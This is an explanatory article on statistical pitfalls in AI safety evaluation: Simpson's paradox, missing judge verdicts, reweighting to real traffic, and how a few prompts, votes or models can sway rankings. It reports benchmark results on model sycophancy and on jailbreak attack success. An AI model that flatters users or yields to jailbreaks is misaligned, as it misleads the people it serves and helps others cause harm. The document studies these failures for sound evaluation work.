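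In usage logs, users choose what to ask, and often which model to ask. *RAW* (2026) uses logs of real conversations to estimate how much a refusal reduces the chance that a user continues. Models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model replies. A simple comparison of refused and answered prompts therefore overstates the effect of refusal. After adjustment, a refusal reduced continuation by 17.4 percentage points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version.

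This kind of adjustment requires both refused and answered prompts of similar risk. If a model refuses nearly every risky prompt, its log contains almost no answered risky prompts for comparison. *RAW* points out that such models can be the ones whose refusals an operator most wants to study.

A developer can also create unequal mixes by routing requests. In Anthropic's tests, no attack succeeded on the requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable is safer than Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter had already sent the most suspicious requests to Opus.

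### Responses that drop out of the count

Even with identical prompts, the samples being compared can differ if evaluators leave out some of the responses. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analyzed 60,112 of them.

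One of the scaffolds, ReAct, lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the scoring program found no valid answer in 1.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's direct responses and 3.4% of its responses with ReAct. ReAct lowers Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points if these responses count as unsafe, but raises it by 0.6 points if they are left out. Someone who plans to use this exact system should count them, since an unusable answer is a failure of some kind. Leaving them out gives a better measure of what the model tends to answer, but only if the missing answers would have resembled the rest.

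The judge can create gaps too. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked an open-weight model without protection and with each of seven safeguards. The language model that judged the results refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 responses. Most of these were successful attacks: a second judge from another developer classed 167 of the 240 as successes. (A human annotator who rechecked 197 of them agreed with the second judge on 77%.)

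Under the main attack, 28 of the 300 responses from the unprotected model had no verdict. The measured success rate depends on what happens to them:

| Treatment of the 28 responses | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failed attacks | 66% |
| Leave them out | about 73% |
| Let the second judge decide | 74% |
| Count them as successful attacks | 75% |

Counting missing verdicts as safe would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards. The exception was a separate model that screens requests and responses. It blocked almost every attack before anything reached the judge, so it had no missing verdicts and its attack success rate would have stayed at 3%. Its apparent benefit over no protection would have shrunk from 71 points to 63. A gap that large remains however missing verdicts are counted, but a difference of a few points between two systems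 might not, especially if one produces more responses that the judge leaves without a verdict.

### A reversal from a missing benchmark

Gringras's results include a nearly full reversal. Without a scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro gave safe responses to 89.6% of its prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 to 85.2%. But Gemini's figure covers only three of the four benchmarks, because Gringras removed its sycophancy responses, which had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sycophancy was by far the hardest benchmark. Opus did best of the five remaining models, and it resisted sycophancy on only 49.0% of prompts.

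Without the 500 sycophancy prompts, Opus's score rises to about 93.8%, ahead of Gemini on the benchmarks that both took. Opus probably leads on each one. On samples of 300 prompts, it scored 96.3% on bias and 98.3% on truthfulness, against 93.7% and 92.7% for Gemini. On refusals, the published totals imply about 88% for Opus and roughly three quarters for Gemini. Gemini would have had to resist sycophancy on about two thirds of the sycophancy prompts to stay ahead over all four benchmarks.

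Gringras states that Gemini's average covers three benchmarks but doesn't mention that the order of the two models changes. There is also reason to be careful about Opus's lead, because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6 and acknowledges that this may have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect.

This example is not a full case of Simpson's paradox because Gemini has no sycophancy result to compare with Opus's. It is hard to find a complete case in published safety data, where one model is ahead in every category but behind overall. Reversals may be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put the probability of a reversal in a random table below 3%. But the tables aren't random when testers send harder prompts to stronger models. Reversals may also go unnoticed because few developers publish the counts for each category that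 would reveal them.

### Averages that cancel and rankings that change

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies the name "Simpson's paradox" to a different pattern. It examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The overall analysis showed no such side effect, but in ambiguous contexts the model became significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Simpson's paradox requires the same pattern in every subgroup, and this one appears only in some. An average that hides harm to some groups is still a serious problem.

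Another of Gringras's scaffolds, map-reduce, provides the clearest example of effects that cancel. The model breaks a task into smaller questions, answers each one separately without seeing the original task, and combines the answers. The table shows how often five models resisted sycophancy on the same set of prompts.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
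| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average change of 0.4 points is correct, but it would badly mislead anyone who uses Opus or Llama. Reweighting can't fix this because the models move in different directions, so different weights only give different averages, and the effect of map-reduce on Opus is visible only in the result for Opus. Reweighting does help when a comparison reverses because of unequal mixes, since equal weights then restore the direction that holds in every category.

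*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post by Gringras about the study, reported that all three scaffolds improved average resistance to sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Those averages still included responses from the wrong Gemini model. Without them, the average gain under map-reduce fell to 0.4 points, while the changes for Opus and Llama stayed the same.

Rankings can also change between benchmarks, and even between question formats, when every model answers the same prompts. On a set of multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored highest at 57.1%, and Opus scored 42.1%. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, Opus scored highest at 75.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. A difference in the mix of prompts can't explain this change, and neither result is a faulty version of the other.

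Gringras estimated how well a combined safety score would distinguish the models if someone replaced the benchmarks and scaffolds with similar ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, this reliability was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The earlier post gave an estimate of 0.00, with an interval up to 0.75, and concluded that reporting each benchmark separately was "a mathematical necessity". The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the newer estimate rests on only five models and its interval includes both a useless score and a very good one. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the estimate rises to 0.58. These results are a good reason not to approve or reject a model on this combined score, but they don't rule out a reliable combined score.

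Capability rankings seem to be more stable. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on the questions that showed the least sign of favouring one model family over another. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between models from different families reversed. In four of the five benchmarks, the reversals beyond those expected from a random selection of questions were concentrated among models with nearly equal scores.

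### Deciding which comparison to trust

An evaluator who finds a reversal can't use another statistical test to decide which comparison to rely on, because the pooled and split figures are both correct. The more detailed comparison isn't always better, either. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) points out that someone can deliberately divide the data so that each part contradicts the pooled result.

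Suppose one model fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts and another on 150 of 1,000. Someone who already knows the results could put 900 of the first model's responses and 700 of the second's into one group, with failure rates of 5% and 4%. The remaining responses form another group, with failure rates of 55% and 41%. The first model is now worse in both groups, although neither model has changed.

The choice between the figures depends on how the data arose, specifically on whether the groups existed before the model did anything or came about partly because of the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers and statisticians analyze the paradox with causal models, an approach that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop.

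In the test of models A and B, each prompt is plain or adversarial before either model sees it. Testers sent more of the adversarial prompts to A, and these prompts cause more failures, so prompt type distorts the overall comparison. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder. The evaluator should compare the models within each prompt type, where A is safer.

The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose each model talks to 1,000 randomly assigned users, and the rows of the table separate conversations that stayed calm from those that turned hostile. Model A's manner annoys people, so 900 of its conversations turn hostile, compared with 100 of B's. A still fails less often in each row. But a company that installs A will also get the hostile conversations it provokes, and 18.1% of its conversations will contain a failure.

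| | Kind of prompt | Tone of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the model replies | Yes | No |
| Why A has more hard cases | Testers sent them | A provoked them |
| Comparison to use | Within each row | Overall |
| Safer choice | A | B |

Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for deciding which variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of choosing one model over another. The variables should not be consequences of that choice, and together they should block every possible connection between the choice and the failures other than the effect being estimated. Whether variables meet these conditions depends on how the test was run, which the table of results doesn't record.

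One variable in Gringras's analysis of map-reduce fails the test because it is itself a result of the scaffold. Map-reduce reduced sycophancy by 4.3 points when the smaller questions didn't mention the user's political leaning, values or opinions, and increased it by 6.2 points when they did. Gringras doesn't treat this difference as a causal effect, because the model writes the smaller questions as part of map-reduce and might mention the user's politics mainly on prompts where map-reduce would have made it more sycophantic anyway. To test whether the mentions cause the harm, a researcher could remove them from some of the smaller questions at random and see whether the final answers change.

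The model also affects length, refusal and remarks about being tested. If one model refuses all but the easiest requests, a comparison limited to answered requests will cover different requests for each model, even if both were given the same list.

The best protection against a reversal is to assign requests to models at random. Both models then get nearly the same mix of requests, even in features that nobody thought to label. In a benchmark, giving both models every prompt makes the mix identical.

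A pooled figure can still answer a different question, such as how many failures a team will have to review. If the table of plain and adversarial prompts recorded a month of real traffic, A failed 181 times and B 48 times, and the team should plan for those numbers. But it would be a mistake to move A's traffic to B to reduce failures. If each model kept its failure rate in each category, B would fail on about 272 of the 1,000 requests that A received, and A would fail on about 29 of B's requests, compared with the 48 on which B failed.

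### Reweighting to the requests that users send

Once an evaluator has decided that the categories are the right ones to compare, the remaining choice is how to weight them. For a company that wants to know what will happen in its own product, the natural weights are the shares of each category in its traffic. If $w_c$ is the share of category $c$ in use and $r_c$ is the failure rate in the test, the expected failure rate in use is

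$$R = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

The shares must add up to 1, and the evaluator must use the same shares for every model. For models A and B, this gives:

| Adversarial share of requests in use | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 27.2% |

Model A leads in every row, as it must if it leads in both categories. Its lead ranges from about one point to nine, depending on the mix.

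Reweighting can make a large test behave like a small one. If the prompts are independent and category $c$ has $n_c$ of them, the variance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_c w_c^2\,\frac{r_c(1-r_c)}{n_c}$$

When 1% of requests in use are adversarial, the standard error of A's 1.2% is about one percentage point. Nearly all of it comes from the 100 plain prompts, on which A failed once. The 900 adversarial prompts hardly affect the answer. The difference between A and B is about as large as its own standard error, so the company couldn't be confident that A is safer for its users. If the two kinds of prompt are weighted equally, the difference is more than twice its standard error.

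The formula also assumes that the failure rate within each category is the same in use as in the test. This requires test inputs to represent the inputs a deployed model receives, which Kaur lists as one of three conditions for any conclusion about real use. Kaur also argues that a harm rate depends both on the model and on how testers try to elicit harm, how they score it, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample. Reweighting corrects the category shares but none of these other factors.

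Gringras's comparison of question formats shows that a category's rate can change with the format even when the questions stay the same. On sycophancy, five models gave acceptable answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% of the time when they answered in their own words. On social bias, the figures were 94.3% and 99.2%. Some of the difference may come from scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the others. Users rarely give a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so a company that reweights multiple-choice results to match its traffic may start from a sycophancy rate that is about 20 points off, even if its traffic data are accurate.

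Some weak evidence suggests that rates can be stable across sets of prompts. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 24.9% of prompts with harmful sexual content drew a response that was harmful in the same way. The figure was 27.1% in the public test, which used different prompts. The models and judges also differed, so the similarity may be partly luck. Neither set of prompts came from real traffic. The study's annotators wrote theirs to cover every category and level of severity, and the public test used existing benchmarks.

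An error in a category's failure rate affects the overall estimate in proportion to that category's share of use. Suppose that only 1% of requests are adversarial and that most of these are old attacks copied from the internet, so A fails on 5% of adversarial requests instead of 20%. The overall estimate for A falls only from 1.2% to 1.0%. But if A fails on 2% of real plain requests instead of 1%, the estimate nearly doubles, from 1.2% to 2.2%. A developer who can check only one category against real use should therefore usually choose the most common one. The developer can draw real requests from that category at random, send them to the model and compare the failure rate with the test's. Finer categories make it more plausible that the test rates match those in real use, since the requests in each category are more alike, but they leave fewer test prompts to estimate each rate.

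If a category has no test results, the evaluator can still calculate limits on the overall failure rate. Suppose 2% of requests concern a topic that the test left out. The failure rate on that topic could be anything from 0% to 100%, so it adds between 0 and 2 percentage points to the overall rate. If the model fails on 1.2% of other requests, the 2-point maximum is larger than the contribution of all the other categories combined.

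## How far a few prompts, families or models can decide a result

Even a group with a small weight can decide an overall failure rate if its own rate is far from the rest. When deleting a handful of prompts, one prompt family or one model would change a conclusion, some people call the result fragile, because a slightly different test would have supported the opposite conclusion. Others answer that those prompts, or that family or model, may be the most important thing the test found.

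The leverage of an observation or group is its capacity to move a result, and its influence is how much removing it changes the result. A group with a lot of leverage can have no influence if it agrees with the rest of the data.

### One family with most of the failures

Suppose a test has 1,050 prompts. One family of 50 prompts has 40 failures, and the other 1,000 prompts have 10. The overall failure rate is 50 in 1,050, or 4.8%. Without that family, it is 10 in 1,000, or 1.0%.

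In an average, a group's leverage is its share of the total weight. Let $w$ be that share, $r_g$ the group's failure rate and $r_0$ the rate for everything else. Removing the group lowers the average by

$$w\,(r_g - r_0) = \frac{50}{1050} \times (80\% - 1\%) \approx 3.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the family had the same 1% failure rate as the rest, its leverage would be unchanged but its influence would be zero. Removing 50 prompts at random would typically change the overall rate by only about 0.15 points.

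An evaluator can change a family's influence on the result by changing the weights. Suppose the other 1,000 prompts come from 200 families of five. Weighting every family equally reduces the large family's share of the weight from 4.8% to 0.5% and lowers the overall failure rate to 1.4%. If the other prompts come from 20 families of 50 instead, equal weighting changes neither figure, and the clustered standard error is about 3.7 points, compared with 0.7 if the prompts are treated as independent.

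Even with the wider interval, 4.8% is a poor summary of this test. Reporting that one family failed 80% of the time and the others 1% is much more informative.

### One model that sets the slope

A single model can dominate a pattern across models even more. In this invented example, ten models each have a capability score and a failure rate. Nine of the capability scores lie between 60 and 68, and the other is 20.

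| Capability score | 20 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (%) | 30 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

For a straight line fitted to $n$ models, the leverage of model $i$ with capability score $x_i$ is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

The average score $\bar{x}$ is 59.6, so the weak model is 39.6 points below it. That distance squared is 1,568, out of a total of 1,802 for all ten models. The weak model's leverage is therefore 0.1 + 1,568/1,802, or 0.97 out of 1. If its failure rate rose by 10 points, the fitted line would rise by 9.7 points at that model's score. The other nine models have an average leverage of about 0.11.

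The failure rate falls by half a point for every extra point of capability across all ten models (correlation −0.93), but rises by the same amount if the weak model is removed (correlation +0.87). A researcher who looked for models far from the line fitted to all ten would not notice the problem, because that line passes within 1.4 points of the weak model.

Leverage depends only on the capability scores, so a researcher can calculate it before running any safety test. Calculating influence also requires the failure rates. Suppose the nine similar models had the same failure rates in reverse order and the weak model failed on 28.7% of prompts. The weak model's leverage would still be 0.97, but removing it would leave the slope at −0.5, because all ten models would follow the same trend.

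Using ranks instead of scores limits the effect of an extreme score. In the original example, the rank correlation is +0.35 with all ten models and +0.87 without the weak one. That is still a large change, but the correlation is positive both times.

Real sets of models can be just as lopsided. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks, including the hijacking test InjecAgent, where one model's rate was 0.42, 21 times the next highest. If a regression used these rates to predict another safety score, that model's leverage would be above 0.99.

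*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) correlates a measure of harmful behaviour with model size, capability and sycophancy in three training environments, then checks the results by leaving out one model at a time. In one environment, PoliticalQA, removing a single model can reduce the rank correlation with size to 0.12 and the one with capability to 0.10. The correlation with size depends strongly on LLaMA-13B, and the correlation with capability depends strongly on Qwen-0.5B, the weakest model.

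The paper's confidence intervals for both correlations nevertheless exclude zero. The intervals come from repeatedly drawing one training run per model, so they reflect variation between training runs. Every draw uses the same set of models, so the intervals can't measure how much the result depends on including LLaMA-13B.

For sycophancy in the same environment, the interval runs from −0.76 to −0.36, but the correlations with one model left out range from −0.03 to 0.44. The paper concludes that removing one model can eliminate or reverse the relation. The two ranges are hard to reconcile because leaving out models one at a time should usually give some values close to the original correlation, so one of the ranges may contain an error.

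### Two votes out of 57,477

The most influential single observation is easy to find, but a small group of observations can also be influential together. With tens of thousands of observations, there are too many groups to try them all. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to search for such groups in rankings of language models.

They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score $\theta$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

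$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

To test whether the top model's position depends on a few votes, Huang and colleagues:

1. fit the scores to all the votes and pair the top model with each of the others, starting with the one closest behind it;
2. calculate approximately, for every vote, how much the gap between the two scores would change without that vote;
3. sort the votes by this number and select the ones that do most to keep the top model ahead;
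4. delete the selected votes, fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

The second step uses a standard approximation based on derivatives, which avoids refitting the scores for every vote. The last step is exact, so any reversal the method reports is real. However, the method can miss votes that have a large effect only in combination, so failing to find a reversal doesn't prove that a ranking is stable.

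Deleting two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model. The paper is inconsistent about which version was first, but it must have been GPT-4-1106-preview, because deleting losses can only help the model that lost. Surprising results like these affect a score most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

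The table compares several datasets. The last column shows how often the leader stayed first in the 100 runs where Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the data at random.

| Data | Size | Deletions that change the leader | Share | Leader survives random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 100% |
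| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 100% |

The two votes are a worst case, chosen from more than 1.6 billion possible pairs because they had this effect, so they do not estimate sampling error. The votes also record which response people preferred, not which was safer, and the models are several generations old.

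Confidence intervals don't remove this sensitivity. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap, and deleting 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

MT-bench was much more stable, and changing its leader required deleting 92 of only 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But it also has only six models, and their results show that stability depends heavily on the gap between the top models. When they removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two, and when they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. The difference between the two platforms may therefore come partly from how close the leading models were. A reversal between nearly equal models is also less serious,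 since someone who picks the wrong one loses little.

The same pattern appears when the judge changes instead of the data. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models on HarmBench using 12 sets of instructions for the judge. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their ranks, and most reversals were among the four in between.

When two models are tested on the same pass-or-fail prompts, the worst case can be found by subtraction. If model B has $d$ more failures than model A, deleting $d+1$ prompts that only B failed puts B ahead, provided that A failed at least one prompt that B passed. In the earlier example, where A had 10 failures and B had 16, deleting seven of the 100 prompts is enough.

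### How evenly a benchmark's subdomains count

Huang and colleagues search for the observations that matter most to a ranking. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, instead measure whether a benchmark's overall score is representative of its parts. They call their measure Harmony and calculate it in four steps:

1. Divide the benchmark into $k$ subdomains by grouping questions on which the model makes similar predictions.
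2. Find each subdomain's share of the questions, $w_i$, and the model's accuracy on it, $a_i$.
3. Give each subdomain a mass $p_i$ proportional to $w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}$, where $\mu$ is the overall accuracy and $b$ is set from the typical spread of the accuracies. The masses add up to 1.
4. Measure how evenly the mass is spread:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The result is 1 if every subdomain has the same mass and close to 0 if one subdomain has nearly all the mass. A subdomain has less mass if it has few questions or if its accuracy is far from the average.

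Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied this to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, then removed questions that were very similar to others and recalculated the scores. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, stayed about the same, while accuracy on PubMedQA, a biomedical test, often changed significantly. They removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony, which by itself makes larger changes likely, but they also checked how much the results depended on the amount removed.

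An earlier version of the paper used ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as an example of a benchmark that biology dominates. In the published breakdown, biology has 24.1% of the questions, the second-largest share of seven subjects, which is enough to affect the overall score substantially if models did much better or worse on biology. But the models do about as well on it as on the other subjects, so removing it would change their scores little. The largest Qwen3 model tested would rise from 84.2% to about 84.4%, and the smallest would fall from 60.7% to about 59.2%.

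A subject with fewer questions can affect a comparison more than a larger one. On a college physics test with 102 questions, Qwen3-4B answered 60 correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 59. Qwen3-4B got 10 of the 14 special relativity questions right, and Qwen3-8B got 7. Without those 14 questions, Qwen3-8B leads 52 to 50.

Harmony can be almost perfect even when one family fails far more often than the rest, which is the kind of family a safety evaluator most needs to find. Suppose there are 21 equal families, with a failure rate of 80% in one and 1% in each of the others. The family with the 80% rate is so far from the average that its mass is practically zero, while the other 20 share the mass equally. Harmony is then $\log 20/\log 21$, or 0.98. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend using it alongside results for each subdomain, not as a substitute for them.

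### Leaving out hazards and developers

Few safety benchmarks report how their results change when a category or model is left out, but readers can calculate some of these changes from published category rates. In the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, leaving out violent crimes, the hazard with the largest gap, lowers the average gap from 7.57 points to 6.8. Leaving out sexual content, the hazard with the smallest gap, raises it to 8.6. The result depends much more on the choice of systems than on any single hazard, because the average gap would be about zero without the three smaller systems.

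*ICAT* (2026) tests how well models that generate video predict physical accidents, with 909 cases in seven hazard categories. Its published scores allow the same calculation for two of the models, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2:

| Category left out | Cases | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Lead of Veo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.239 | 0.147 | 0.092 |
| Thermal and fire | 291 | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.087 |
| Electrical | 236 | 0.253 | 0.146 | 0.107 |
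| Mechanical impact and falling | 105 | 0.240 | 0.151 | 0.088 |
| Chemical reaction | 104 | 0.233 | 0.135 | 0.098 |
| Pressure burst and release | 82 | 0.228 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| Crushing and entanglement | 64 | 0.240 | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| Laser and radiation | 27 | 0.236 | 0.147 | 0.088 |

Veo's lead hardly depends on any one category, and leaving one out couldn't reverse it, because Veo has the higher score in all seven. The laser category has one of Veo's highest scores, 0.348, but only 27 cases, so leaving it out changes Veo's overall score by just 0.003. If every category counted equally, leaving it out would change the score by 0.013. According to the paper, categories this small can't support a stable ranking of which hazards are hardest to predict. Giving them equal weight would therefore also make the overall score noisier.

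Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, models from different developers differed in safety. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), the effect size was 0.34 for harmful behaviour in fictional scenarios and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks. When they left out one developer at a time, the effect size ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for harmful behaviour and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreak resistance, so the differences are not due to one unusually safe or unsafe developer.

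Results for single prompts are much less stable. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used nine models to estimate the difficulty of safety test items on a log-odds scale, then repeated the estimates, leaving out one model at a time. In every category, the estimated difficulty of at least one item moved by more than 10 units, which changes the odds of failure by a factor of more than 22,000. The paper doesn't identify the cause. On some items, only one model may behave differently from the others, so the difficulty estimate depends almost entirely on that model.

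### A defect in a ranking, a finding in a search

People use rankings to choose a model for future requests. If the order of two models depends on a few prompts, another equally good set of prompts could easily reverse it. This is a defect, and a worse one if the evaluator presents the ranking as settled.

A search for rare harm is different because its purpose is to find the few prompts that fail. Deleting the four flagged prompts from Anthropic's Claude 2 test, for instance, would bring its failure rate to zero. Any low failure rate is "fragile" in this sense, but the failures still matter, and forecasts of rare behaviour even rely on a test's few worst prompts.

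*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions from the RadSaFE-200 benchmark. On the average question, 12.0% of models made a high-risk error. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 52.9% and 97.1% did, often by choosing the same wrong answer. If the benchmark has 200 questions, as its name suggests, those 15 account for between a third and 60% of all high-risk errors. Without them, the average would be between 5% and 9%.

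Someone ranking the models could reasonably worry that just 15 questions have so much influence. A hospital should start with those questions, because most of the models it might buy would make the same dangerous mistake on them. Switching models may not help, but providing better information might, since the average rate of high-risk errors across all questions fell to 2.6% when the researchers gave the models clean evidence.

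The two readings are compatible even when the same test serves both purposes. Suppose that model A fails on three prompts out of 1,000, and model B on eight different ones. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for ranking A above B. But B's eight failures are real, and its developer should fix them whether or not B is less safe than A.

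An influential prompt may also have been scored wrongly, because the judge misread the response or the answer key is wrong, so evaluators should check the most influential items by hand. They should delete an item only if they find an error that would have disqualified it whatever its effect on the result. In the Chatbot Arena data, a newer language model's judgments differed from both of the votes that decided the lead. Those votes are unusual, but they still express preferences, and deleting them for being unusual would bias the ranking towards popular opinion.

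### Reading a leave-one-out table

A leave-one-family-out table shows the result recomputed with each family removed in turn. In the example with 1,050 prompts, suppose the other prompts form 20 families of 50, and ten of those families have one failure each.

| Family left out | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| The family with 40 failures | 1.0% |
| A family with one failure | 4.9% |
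| A family with no failures | 5.0% |

The table shows which family affects the rate most, and by how much. The range from 1.0% to 5.0% is not a confidence interval and gives little indication of how high the rate could be on other prompts. A new set of 21 families might include two that fail as badly as this one, which would give a rate of about 8.5%. Observing one such family in 21 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 24% for the true share of such families.

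Leaving out one model at a time is useful for claims about a group of models, such as a correlation between capability and safety. It adds nothing to an ordinary comparison of two models' failure rates, because those don't depend on any third model. (Bradley–Terry scores do, since each model's score depends on the strength of its opponents.)

Both kinds of table can miss a problem when two groups shift the result in the same direction. Suppose the regression example had a second weak model, also with a capability score of 20 and a failure rate of 30%. Each weak model would have a leverage of 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the single one. Leaving out either model would keep the slope at about −0.5, because the other would still be in the data, so the table would show no problem. Leaving out both would change the slope to +0.5. Statisticians call this masking. An evaluator who suspects it can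 leave out related groups together, such as all models below a certain size or all prompts that use the same attack.

No table of this kind can replace new data. Wang and colleagues found a correlation between capability and safety in fictional scenarios, but it weakened when they added 19 models and was close to zero among the new models alone. For the family with 40 failures, the evaluator can likewise write new requests of the same kind, with different wording and scenarios, and test those. If the model fails on them too, the weakness extends beyond the original template. If it doesn't, the problem may be specific to that template, but the developer still has to fix it.
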